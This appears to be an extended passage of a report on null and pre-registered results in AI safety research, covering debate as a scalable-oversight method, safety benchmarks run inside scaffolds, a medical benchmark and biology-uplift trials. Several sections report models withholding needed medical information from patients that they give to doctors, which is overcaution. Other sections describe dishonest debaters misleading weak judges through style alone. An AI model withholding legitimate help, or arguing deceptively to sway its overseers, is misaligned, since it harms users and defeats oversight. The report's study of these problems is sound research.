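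The team compared debate with consultancy, in which a single arguer defends one answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, another null result. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. In its consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one.

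The positive result was far from conclusive, because it rested on 250 sessions and the researchers added consultancy only after several months of data collection. Quotations alone had produced the best accuracy in the single-turn experiment, but none of the four conditions in this one gave judges only quotations, so the quotations may account for part of the 84%.

The 2022 and 2023 experiments also tested different things. In 2022, judges could skim the story and were right about three times in four without any arguments, so the arguments could add little. The 2023 judges couldn't see the story, so they began close to even odds and had to rely on the arguers. Michael and colleagues warned that their accuracies weren't comparable with those from 2022. They suspected that three differences had made success more likely: longer debates, questions from the judge and a larger gap in knowledge.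 They also argued that hiding the story is closer to supervising an AI system that knows much more than its supervisor, which seems right.

Earlier researchers had suggested that GPT-4 might do better with more work on its prompts. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, put much more effort into the AI debaters. They generated up to 16 versions of each speech and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, and judges saw only quotations from the story, as in the earlier work. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, compared with 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Language-model judges reached 76%, 54% and 48%, respectively. The model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

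| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | Arguers | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | Freelance writers | 72% to 74% (quotations only) | 68% to 72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Up to 5 minutes | Freelance writers | 75% (quotations only) | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations only | Mostly student debaters | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
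| Michael and colleagues | Quotations only | GPT-4 | 80% (consultancy) | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quotations only | Optimised language models | 78% (consultancy), 60% (no help) | 88% |

So many conditions changed at once that the table can't show which of them mattered. Later tests provide evidence against some of them. In Khan's study, human judges who could ask questions were no more accurate than those who only read a transcript. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, a 2024 study that trained debaters on the same kind of question, found judges equally accurate after one turn and after two. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* also reported promising results, from work that Khan's team summarised as a single turn of debate. The NYU group had first thought that replies between the arguers were missing, but these results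 make replies look less important than hiding the story from the judge. However, most of this evidence comes from model judges, and none of these experiments varied only the judge's access to the story.

### Debate without a hidden text

Future AI systems may reason better than their supervisors as well as having read more. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

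Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Consultancy is probably a weak baseline, as the researchers acknowledged, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that consultancy can encourage judges to trust a machine too readily. Another method could therefore beat consultancy just by misleading judges less.

Debate did less well when compared with judges answering the questions alone. It helped most of the judges when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, but judges who could read the article did better still. That fits the 2022 results, in which judges could see the story. When debaters and judge had the same information, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no reliable difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1), and reduced the accuracy of the weakest judge and the judge that was as strong as the debaters.

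In another comparison, one AI system argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, as it might in real use. Judges noticed wrong answers much more often when there was an opponent, but they also rejected more correct ones. Kenton and colleagues considered their results weakly promising, partly because they had only prompted models to debate rather than training them on the outcomes, as originally proposed.

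### Where the evidence stands in 2026

The models in those experiments are long out of date, and more recent studies have used judges who already hold opinions on the topic. Michael's team had listed this as an untested condition, since its judges started with no strong view of the stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views of COVID-19 assessed factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with gains of about seven points in both groups. Consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

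*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also compares judges' answers before and after a debate. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). The paper claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but it reports a p-value of 1.0 for this increase, so the claim has no statistical support. Results for weaker AI judges ranged from significant improvements to declines.

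Comparing people with their own earlier answers is closer to the NYU group's 2022 question of whether arguments help at all. But some of the gain could come from thinking about the question twice, or from facts that a neutral summary would also have supplied.

Other recent evidence is mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate as a source of training rewards, which is closer to its intended use, and reports a benefit on tasks with checkable solutions. It also summarises a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system, but success became less likely in all four games as the supervised system grew stronger. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) specifies the facts and conclusion of each speech separately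 from its style. If changing only the style can alter a verdict, a dishonest debater could win without better evidence.

The case for debate is strongest when people lack information that the arguers can quote and software can verify. The human studies of 2025 and 2026 suggest that debate can also correct mistaken beliefs to a moderate degree. There is much less reason to expect it to help a weak AI judge that already has all the relevant information. No experiment in this section shows that debate would work on systems far more capable than their judges.

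### Did the null results save work or discourage it?

Published failures can spare researchers repeated work, though the clearest example here is small and involves only one research group. Its two-turn experiment reused the arguments from its single-turn experiment and left out the condition without quotations, because the earlier paper had shown that quotations helped.

Michael's team also avoided the 2022 set-up, though not necessarily because of the null results. The researchers discussed the earlier papers in detail but did not credit them for the new design, and they attributed several choices to their own pilots. For example, they let judges ask questions because pilot debates without judges' questions were confusing and often ended too early.

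The opposing worry is that a published null result may end a promising line of research too soon. Suppose a researcher gives debate a 30% chance of being useful, and expects a useful form of debate to succeed in only half of reasonable set-ups. After one failure, even in a perfectly reliable experiment, the estimate should fall to about 18%. A second failure in an unrelated set-up should reduce it to about 10%, but a second failure in nearly the same set-up should hardly change it. The two-turn experiment used the same stories and opening arguments as the single-turn one, and again let judges see the text, so its null result added little evidence. Whether an 18% chance justifies another experiment depends on how long the experiment would take, and Michael's took nearly a year.

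No one can tell how many other groups lost interest in debate after 2022, because projects that never start leave no papers. The people who knew the results best kept working on it. Samuel Bowman co-wrote both null papers and the positive papers by Michael's and Khan's teams, and Ethan Perez worked on the single-turn experiment and on Khan's. They knew how narrow the failed set-up had been. An outsider who had read only the titles of the two null papers might well have given up on debate.

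A null result can keep other researchers from repeating a failed set-up without leading them to abandon the method, but only if the paper makes clear whether the set-up or the method failed.

### What others need from a negative paper

The 2022 papers made their negative results easier to interpret. They stated how long judges could see the story, who wrote the arguments, how long the arguments were and how everyone was paid, which allowed Michael's team to list the differences between the studies precisely. The single-turn paper separated the effect of the quotations from that of the arguments. The ratings in the two-turn paper made it harder to blame the failure on bad writing. The group also released 2,944 arguments and the judges' decisions, so others could look for explanations it had missed.

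Neither paper reported how large a benefit its data could rule out, which readers need to know when deciding whether to try a variation.

The conclusion also has to be as narrow as the experiment, because it is hard to show that a method never works. The single-turn study's conclusion might have read, "When judges had 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words and a few relevant quotations, one short argument for each answer did not make them more accurate." Nothing published since contradicts that sentence, but the two-turn paper's broader claim about reading comprehension was contradicted after 13 months.

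Researchers should report conditions even if they don't think those conditions caused the failure. In 2022 the NYU group suspected that the lack of replies had caused it, and tested that next. The judges' access to the story now looks like the more important difference, but later readers would have had trouble spotting it if the group had mentioned it only in passing.

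## Pre-registered tests of AI safety benchmarks

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether safety scores still hold when a model runs inside a scaffold, which is software that calls a model several times, gives it tools or divides its task into parts. Most published safety scores come from a bare model that answers each question in a single call, although people often use the same model inside a scaffold. Unlike the NYU group in its 2022 debate papers, Gringras reported how large an effect his data could rule out, and he registered that limit in advance.

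Gringras tested six models in their February 2026 versions: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. He gave them 2,617 questions from four sources:

- BBQ (800 questions) tests for social bias. Some of its passages don't contain the answer, and the right response is then that nobody can tell.
- TruthfulQA (817 questions) tests for common misconceptions.
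- XSTest and OR-Bench (500 prompts, treated as one benchmark) test whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that sound dangerous.
- A sycophancy set (500 questions) tests whether a model sides with an opinion the user has just expressed.

Each model answered the questions in four ways:

1. Direct: one call, with no scaffold.
2. ReAct: the model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad.
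3. Critic: a second copy of the model reviews the answer for safety and accuracy, and the first copy may revise it once.
4. Map-reduce: the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the results.

This produced 62,808 answers. Gringras excluded 2,696, mostly because a provider had served an older Gemini model than his protocol specified, and analysed the other 60,112.

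### What the plan fixed

The plan on the Open Science Framework contained the hypotheses, the statistical model, the scoring and exclusion rules, and the size of change that would count as negligible. The main hypotheses concerned whether scaffolds change safety scores, whether the change differs between models and between benchmarks, and whether it grows as scaffolds become more complex.

Gringras also made four specific predictions, and the data clearly supported only one. As he predicted, the critic raised the share of non-sycophantic answers, by 2.1 percentage points (p = 0.009). He also predicted that no scaffold would change TruthfulQA scores, but map-reduce lowered them from 83.5% to 64.2%. Without a pre-registered plan, he could have presented that drop as expected.

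Software scored 81% of the answers by extracting the chosen letter and comparing it with the answer key. For the other 19%, which came from the refusal benchmark, another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether the model had complied. A critic's comments might bias the judge towards rating the final answer as safe, so Gringras gave each answer a random identifier and removed traces of the scaffold, the reasoning and the model's identity.

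Opus 4.6 agreed with about 95% of the judge's verdicts in a validation sample. GPT-5.2 agreed less well in a smaller check, with a kappa of 0.49 on this benchmark (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The choice of judge greatly affected the results. In an earlier version of the paper, Gringras departed from the plan and detected refusals by matching keywords. That method would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings. For example, calls inside a scaffold appeared to leak information 39.3% of the time under keyword matching, but 4.4% of the time under the registered judge. Because the plan named the judge, anyone who compared the plan with the earlier version could have spotted the departure.

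### Equivalence testing

Across the four benchmarks, models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when called directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The drops with ReAct and the critic are each about 0.8 points when calculated from unrounded rates, and both are statistically significant (p = 0.017, after a correction for testing three scaffolds).

With about 15,000 answers in each condition, even a tiny change can be statistically significant. An equivalence test is a way to check whether the change is small enough to ignore. Gringras registered a margin of 2 points in either direction, which he considered the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model.

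The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests. One tests whether the scaffold lowers safety by at least 2 points, and the other whether it raises safety by at least 2 points. If researchers reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, they conclude that the true change is less than 2 points in either direction. They can reach the same conclusion by checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between -2 and +2 points, because that interval leaves 5% on each side.

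The interval runs from −1.19 to −0.30 points for ReAct and from −1.37 to −0.28 for the critic, so both pass. Map-reduce lowered safety by 7.3 points, far outside the margin.

Significance and equivalence are separate questions, and the study contains an example of each combination of answers.

| Comparison with direct calls | Change (points) | 90% interval | Significant? | Equivalent? | Meaning |
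|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, all benchmarks | −0.8 | −1.19 to −0.30 | Yes | Yes | A small change |
| Map-reduce, TruthfulQA | −19.35 | −20.54 to −18.14 | Yes | No | A large change |
| ReAct, sycophancy | +0.28 | −1.13 to +1.70 | No | Yes | No change that matters |
| Map-reduce, sycophancy | +0.24 | −1.54 to +2.07 | No | No | Unclear |

The last two rows have almost the same average change, and both would have appeared as "no effect" in a paper that reported only significance. The data rule out a 2-point change in one case but narrowly fail to in the other.

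The two small drops are no longer statistically significant if either Opus or GPT-5.2 is excluded. They also lose significance in a cruder analysis that doesn't account for the same questions appearing in every condition, though the two scaffolds still pass the equivalence test in that analysis.

The verdict depends on the margin. With a margin of 1 point, neither scaffold would have passed, so someone who chose the margin after seeing the intervals could have produced either result. It is also debatable whether 2 points is small. A drop of 0.8 points means about 8,000 more failures in a million similar requests. That might be tolerable if the failures are refusals of harmless questions, but hardly if they are instructions for making a weapon. Gringras did not test requests for such instructions.

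### What the averages hid

The table shows the change in points on each benchmark, with an asterisk where the result is equivalent to a direct call.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.21* | −7.55 | −8.31 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.63* | +4.13 | −19.35 |
| Refusal (XSTest and OR-Bench) | −5.24 | −0.48* | +6.68 |
| Sycophancy | +0.28* | +2.06 | +0.24 |

Only four of the twelve results are equivalent. The critic passed the pooled test because its gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy offset most of its loss on BBQ. It would have failed if more of the pooled questions had come from BBQ.

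The drop in accuracy on BBQ may not be what most people would call a loss of safety. The critic lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer, but raised it from 96.8% to 98.6% when it didn't. The critic probably made models more inclined to say that the answer couldn't be determined, even when the passage gave it.

The differences between models are larger still. Under map-reduce, Opus's share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average change across the five models with sycophancy data was 0.4 points, so someone deploying Opus who relied on that average would have missed its 16.8-point drop.

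Gringras had planned to test whether scaffolds affect some models differently from others, and the data left almost no doubt that they do. He had not predicted the contrast between Opus and Llama, but chose it afterwards as the clearest case. Choosing a contrast this way can exaggerate it, but each change has a standard error of only about three points, so chance is unlikely to explain changes of 17 and 19 points.

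Even an average on a single benchmark can hide changes in individual answers. On a separate set of factual questions, the net change under map-reduce was only 0.8 points across all models, but 30.9% of the answers switched between right and wrong.

### When a registered measure misleads

Map-reduce lowered safety scores, but this does not show that it made the models less safe. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the model usually left out the answer options when it split a question into parts. Gringras recorded the calls for 150 questions. The options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step, but in at most five of the inputs to any of the calls that answered the parts. In the final call, the model received the full question again, but had to choose an option based on answers written without the options.

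He then repeated the experiment on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, this time including the answer options in every part. Opus had given 189 safe answers when called directly and 157 under map-reduce, and it gave 186 with the options restored. The corresponding counts for DeepSeek were 162, 101 and 141. Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the models and none of it for Llama.

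In another experiment, models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of non-sycophantic answers was 33.7% for multiple choice and 53.3% for open-ended. Software scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the gap may partly reflect the scoring. Gringras fixed the design before running this experiment but did not register it, and he labels the experiment exploratory.

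The registered analysis correctly established that scores fall under map-reduce, but only the unregistered work found that much of the drop probably came from the test's format. Gringras calls the drop "operationally real" because anyone who ran these benchmarks through the same scaffold would see it. But users seldom send multiple-choice questions, so the drop may poorly predict what they would experience.

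### The specification curve

Gringras counted an answer with no readable letter as unsafe, but he could reasonably have left it out. In a specification curve, researchers rerun the analysis under many combinations of such defensible choices and plot the results in order of size. A finding that appears under only a few combinations probably depends on one of the choices.

His main curve covered 18 analyses, which combined three sets of benchmarks (all four, without sycophancy, and without the refusal benchmark), three sets of models (all six, without Opus, and without DeepSeek) and two ways of treating unreadable answers. Map-reduce lowered the odds of a safe answer (the ratio of safe to unsafe answers) by 27% to 49%, and the drop was significant in all 18 analyses. The critic's effect was significant in 15 and ReAct's in 12.

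A broader, exploratory curve covered 384 analyses that varied nine choices. Map-reduce lowered safety in 249 of the 256 analyses that included it. The critic, which had slightly lowered safety in the main result, significantly improved it in 74% of the analyses. The direction of the critic's small effect therefore depends much more on how one analyses the data than the drop under map-reduce does.

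These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because the 18 analyses use largely the same answers and are far from independent confirmations. Gringras had also listed 29 choices in advance and registered between 1,000 and 2,000 analyses, but the main curve is much smaller than planned and varies only three choices.

A specification curve also can't detect an error that affects every analysis. In a side experiment with ready-made agent frameworks, the scoring code counted the word "I" in sentences such as "I can determine that" as an answer option. This inflated the gap between two frameworks on one test, which fell from 48 points to 15 after the correction. In another test, the code had left out the answer options, so no model could choose "unknown" and all of them looked biased. Gringras found both errors by reading the raw prompts and answers.

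### Departures from the plan

The worst mistake was in the plan itself. Gringras had registered 500 questions as a test of sycophancy, but they came from the wrong category of a published collection. They asked about facts, such as whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models. A wrong answer to such a question shows that the model is misinformed rather than sycophantic.

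He noticed the mistake after data collection had begun. In an addendum to the registration, he replaced the questions with 500 from the right category, in which a user states an opinion and asks for the model's. He kept the 12,000 answers to the original questions as a control to check whether scaffolds also disrupt factual recall. No scaffold significantly lowered accuracy on these original questions.

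Registration didn't reveal the mistake, because nothing in the process required anyone to read the questions. A reviewer of a registered report might have caught it. But once the plan was public, Gringras couldn't drop the original questions without leaving a visible gap. Still, his one successful prediction, that the critic would reduce sycophancy, relies on the replacement questions, and its credibility depends partly on what he had seen before choosing them. The original questions are also a weaker control than they appear, because he used them as one only after they had failed in another role.

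The paper's log of departures from its plan has nine entries. Four are now marked "resolved" because the current version follows the plan on those points, including the choice of judge. The other five are still departures or additions.

| Element | Registered plan | What Gringras did |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five | Six, adding Mistral before unblinding |
| Main analysis | A mixed model with a separate baseline for each question | A logistic regression that adjusts for repeated questions |
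| Limit on answer length | 1,024 tokens for direct calls, 2,048 in scaffolds | 1,024 for all, by mistake |
| Specification curve | About 1,000 to 2,000 analyses | 18 in the main curve, 384 in the exploratory one |
| Length of context | Not specified | Short only, with long contexts kept for the specification curve |

The limit on answer length is the most worrying, because an answer cut off inside a scaffold can look like a loss of safety. On the refusal benchmark, Gemini's final call ran to at least 1,000 tokens for 42% of the logged answers. Without Gemini, the drop with ReAct shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.4.

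A follow-up study with its own registration departed further from its plan. The plan called for new questions, but all 600 had already appeared in the main study. Gringras also didn't run the registered tests or apply the registered exclusions. He calls the results descriptive, which is fair, but a reader who saw only the registration number would trust them too much.

### Missing scores in a medical benchmark

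Departures from the registered plan had more serious consequences in *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), another registered study by the same researcher, which examined whether models withhold medical information that people need. Gringras wrote 60 scenarios, of which 44 formed pairs with one version from a patient and one from a doctor. In one pair, a patient has ten days of alprazolam left, can't find a doctor willing to prescribe more, and asks how to reduce the dose safely. A psychiatrist asks about the same case. Opus gave the psychiatrist a schedule but refused to give the patient one.

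Six models produced 3,600 responses, ten for each scenario. The design called for two scores per response, one from Gemini 3 Flash and a more detailed one from Opus. Gemini scored the whole set, but only 245 of the 785 Opus scores behind the paper's main results came from it. The other 540, more than two-thirds, came from a pilot, although Gringras's plan had ruled out pilot data.

He lists the departures in an appendix and repeats this one in the text. He also discloses that he did not keep the full records for the 245 scores, so nobody can recompute some of the results. Earlier versions of the paper mistakenly compared the two scorers on different responses.

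The central prediction held under both scorers. On a scale from 0 to 4, where higher scores mean more harmful omissions, responses to patients scored 0.38 higher than responses to doctors under Opus's scoring and 0.22 higher under Gemini's. But the two scorers gave different results for individual models. Under Opus's scoring, the gap was largest for Opus itself (0.65) and smaller for Llama (0.38), while under Gemini's it was 0.06 for Opus and 0.83 for Llama. The evidence that models in general tell patients less is therefore stronger than the evidence about Opus in particular.

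The plan was most useful for handling empty responses. GPT-5.2 returned no text for 73 of its 220 doctor prompts and for none of its patient prompts. If an empty response counts as a maximal omission, GPT-5.2 appears to treat doctors worse than patients, with a gap of −0.52. Excluding empty responses changes the gap to +0.41, in line with the other models. The registration had already specified this exclusion. If Gringras had chosen it after seeing these numbers, readers could fairly have suspected him of choosing the answer he wanted.

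He didn't follow that rule everywhere. When testing the hypothesis that every model commits harmful omissions, he included the empty responses and found support in all six models. He also reports the registered analysis, which supports the hypothesis in only five, with p = 0.08 for GPT-5.2.

The results did not support another registered prediction, that models with more safety training would show a larger gap. The test included only five models, so the results were far too imprecise to rule out a relationship.

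### When an intervention may not have taken hold

A plan can also leave open how to interpret a failed intervention. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reported four pre-registered studies with 1,584 simulations of groups of AI agents. The first study varied how many agents in a group of ten were instructed to behave ethically. As that number rose, scores on an index of "collective pathology" fell in English but rose in Japanese (p = 0.038). Fukui calls this reversal "alignment backfire".

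In the third study, Fukui told some agents to think and act as individuals, to see whether this would counteract the harmful patterns. Instead, these agents became the main source of the problems, and conformity in the groups stayed above 84%. He interprets this as a direct demonstration that a treatment can cause the harm it was meant to cure.

The high conformity suggests a simpler possibility, that the instructions never made the agents act as individuals. If so, the study shows that these instructions failed, but not what would happen if agents became more independent. Psychologists guard against this problem with a manipulation check, which measures whether an intervention changed what it was supposed to change. Because researchers can explain almost any outcome afterwards, a plan should state what the check must show and how they will interpret the main result if the check fails.

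Fukui's summaries of the other studies are also generous, despite registration. The second study covered 16 languages, and he reports that eight showed "amplification or null effects" while eight showed the expected benefit. Grouping null effects with reversals makes the backfire look more widespread than it may be. He also reports a correlation between the pattern and a measure of how readily cultures accept hierarchy, although the p-value was 0.064. In the fourth study, the benefit in English appeared in all three model families, but the reversal in Japanese depended on the model.

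### How rare registration is

Gringras writes in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that pre-registration is "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, but he gives no count to support this. His own second benchmark and Fukui's four studies are exceptions. *IatroBench* cites another, a registered trial by Bean and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. In that trial, people who used language models for medical advice did no better than a control group, although the models on their own identified the condition 94.9% of the time.

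A few exceptions are compatible with "virtually". The claim also depends on whether trials with human participants count as safety evaluations, because such trials have a tradition of registration that benchmark studies lack. Gringras and Fukui are both physicians, and Bean's trial appeared in a medical journal, which suggests that registration is arriving from medicine. These examples can't show how common registration is, which would take a systematic survey like the one of alignment papers discussed in the section on reporting codes.

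Gringras and Fukui each wrote alone, and none of their three papers lists a journal or conference that has accepted it. A co-author or reviewer might have noticed the wrong sycophancy questions or the shortage of Opus scores earlier.

Gringras also built the software for *Safety Under Scaffolding* mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he was testing. The code treats all models alike, but prompts and scoring rules developed with Opus might still suit the way it answers. A small change to a scoring rule can have a large effect. In one condition, accepting the last valid answer instead of the first raised accuracy on BBQ from 76.7% to 93.0% for Llama, which tends to reason at length before answering.

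Without Opus, the drop under map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 points to 5.6 but remains highly significant, so the main finding doesn't depend on Opus. This check can't show whether the software favoured Opus over the other models. Gringras acknowledges this, has released his code, and asks an independent team to repeat the study with software built using a different model.

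## A null result on AI help with laboratory biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with the laboratory skills involved in building a virus, and found no significant advantage over the internet alone. The medical trial by Bean and colleagues also found that people with language models did no better than people without them. That result was bad news for anyone hoping to sell a medical chatbot, but a null result is good news for the developer when the task is dangerous.

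### The trial

The research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks with low-risk materials. Staff told them the goal of each task but not how to achieve it.

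The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. This removed one possible reason for missing a real effect. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the table, the numbers of people for the individual tasks were calculated from the published percentages.

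| Outcome | Language models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Difference in points (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 0.192 |
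| Pipetting (warm-up) | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 0.329 |
| RNA measurement | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 0.290 |

Hong and colleagues report that they registered the trial on AsPredicted before participants began work. They registered a fuller statistical plan there after the trial had started, but before the analysts learned who had been in which group. They had planned the primary outcome, the separate test of each later task and the analysis of how quickly people succeeded.

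Before unblinding, the team also replaced the registered z-test with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better. After the trial ended, but still before unblinding, it lowered the standard for success at virus production because participants had received too little material to meet the original one. That change affected the primary outcome, so it is important that the team was still blinded when it made the change.

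The team planned one-sided tests and did not tighten the significance threshold to allow for testing several tasks. Both choices made it easier to find that the models helped. Even so, there was no significant benefit on any task among all 153 participants. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions or finished early, the benefit was significant for cell culture, where 51 of 64 people with language models succeeded, compared with 40 of 64 without (p = 0.025). People with language models also succeeded about six days sooner at cell culture. The paper's discussion says that access "did improve" cell culture, which is a little strong for a result that was not significant in the main analysis.

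### What the null excludes

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The difference between the groups is 4/77 − 5/76, or −1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.052 × 0.948/77 + 0.066 × 0.934/76), or 3.8 points. The approximate 95% interval is therefore −1.4 ± 1.96 × 3.8, or about −9 to +6 points. This formula is unreliable with so few successes. The interval in the table comes from a better method and is slightly wider.

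The trial does rule out the effect its designers had planned for. They had assumed that language models would raise the completion rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, a gain of 21.6 points. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted a rise from 12% to 27%, a gain of 15 points. Both gains are well above the upper limit of 6.9 points.

When the predictions are expressed as ratios, though, the trial excludes neither. Both amount to slightly more than a doubling, and the 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial shows that beginners with mid-2025 models did not succeed in large numbers, but it doesn't rule out that the models doubled their chances.

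With five successes in the internet group, at least 13 people with language models would have had to succeed for Fisher's test to give p < 0.05 (again calculated from the counts). Twelve successes would have given p = 0.06, and the paper would have reported no significant difference.

Hong and colleagues put the trial's power at 36% to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling. From a base of 6.6%, these would be completion rates of about 12% and 17%. The power figures seem to assume the z-test from the original registration. A rough calculation for the exact test that replaced it gives power of about 24% and 59%. So if language models had raised the completion rate to 12%, the trial would have failed to detect the effect at least six times in ten, and perhaps three times in four.

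The team had reason to think its sample was large enough, because about 75 people per group would have given 90% power if the tasks had been as easy as the pilot work suggested. But detecting a doubling from 6.6% with the same power would have required roughly 350 people per group.

### The estimate of 1.4

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that language models make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%.

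The paper describes this analysis as post hoc. It gains precision by assuming that effects are similar across tasks, so the many successes on easier tasks inform the estimates for harder ones. For the core tasks together, the model gives a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The model's ratio may well be closer to the truth, but it depends on an assumption that the team had not pre-registered.

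This interval and the one for the registered outcome happen to have the same upper limit, 2.62, so they are easy to confuse. Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the likely range as 0.69 to 2.4 directly after reporting the primary outcome, but that range comes from the post-hoc model. The registered analysis is consistent with anything from a large drop in success to more than a doubling.

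In another exploratory analysis, Hong's team divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that the language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who reach a late step have already passed the earlier ones, so the same few people are counted repeatedly. Better evidence comes from a model of how far each person got, which gave a probability between 81% and 96% on every task that the language-model group got further, so a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

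### When a null is good news

By convention in statistics, anyone who claims an effect has to prove it. This makes it harder for researchers who invent a safety method to get the significant result they usually hope for, but it helps a company that tests its model for a dangerous ability, because the company usually hopes to find nothing. A small sample, a very hard task or a strict threshold for significance makes it more likely that the company can report no significant risk.

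OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an early example, tested whether GPT-4 helped 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students find information about biological threats. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students on a ten-point scale.

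OpenAI reported that neither difference was significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. It had tested five measures on five tasks in two groups. If the correction covered all 50 combinations, the threshold would have been p < 0.001. OpenAI noted in a footnote that if it had tested only total accuracy, that difference would have been significant.

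The correction makes a large difference in a study this small. Most researchers would call a 0.7 standard deviation increase in scores substantial. If GPT-4 had that effect, a one-sided test with 25 people in each group would detect it about 79% of the time at the 5% threshold, but only about 23% of the time at 0.1%. These percentages were calculated for this report and are not OpenAI's figures.

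Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued in a blog post that the correction was inappropriate. He wrote that researchers use it to avoid making many comparisons and picking out one that looks significant by chance, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate. He thought OpenAI had probably understated the risk by accident, and called for a larger study of experts with a single pre-registered test.

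Some of his other arguments were weaker. He noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen by chance one time in 32 if the tasks were independent coin tosses. But the same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to include a few stronger experts could have led on every one. He also cited the four of 25 experts with GPT-4 who reached a high score on one task, compared with one of 25 without it. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.17 for that difference.

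Marcus is right about the main point, although it is easier to call total accuracy the obvious measure after reading in a footnote that it was significant. Registering a primary outcome would have settled the matter by preventing OpenAI from weakening the result with 49 other tests and critics from choosing the outcome afterwards.

To its credit, OpenAI included the footnote and acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects. It also wrote that missing a real risk may be far worse than raising a false alarm, and that common statistical methods guard mainly against false alarms. It had a good reason to keep the study small, because every participant would learn something about biological threats. But to support its headline finding that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift", OpenAI needed an upper limit on the effect, which a non-significant test does not provide.

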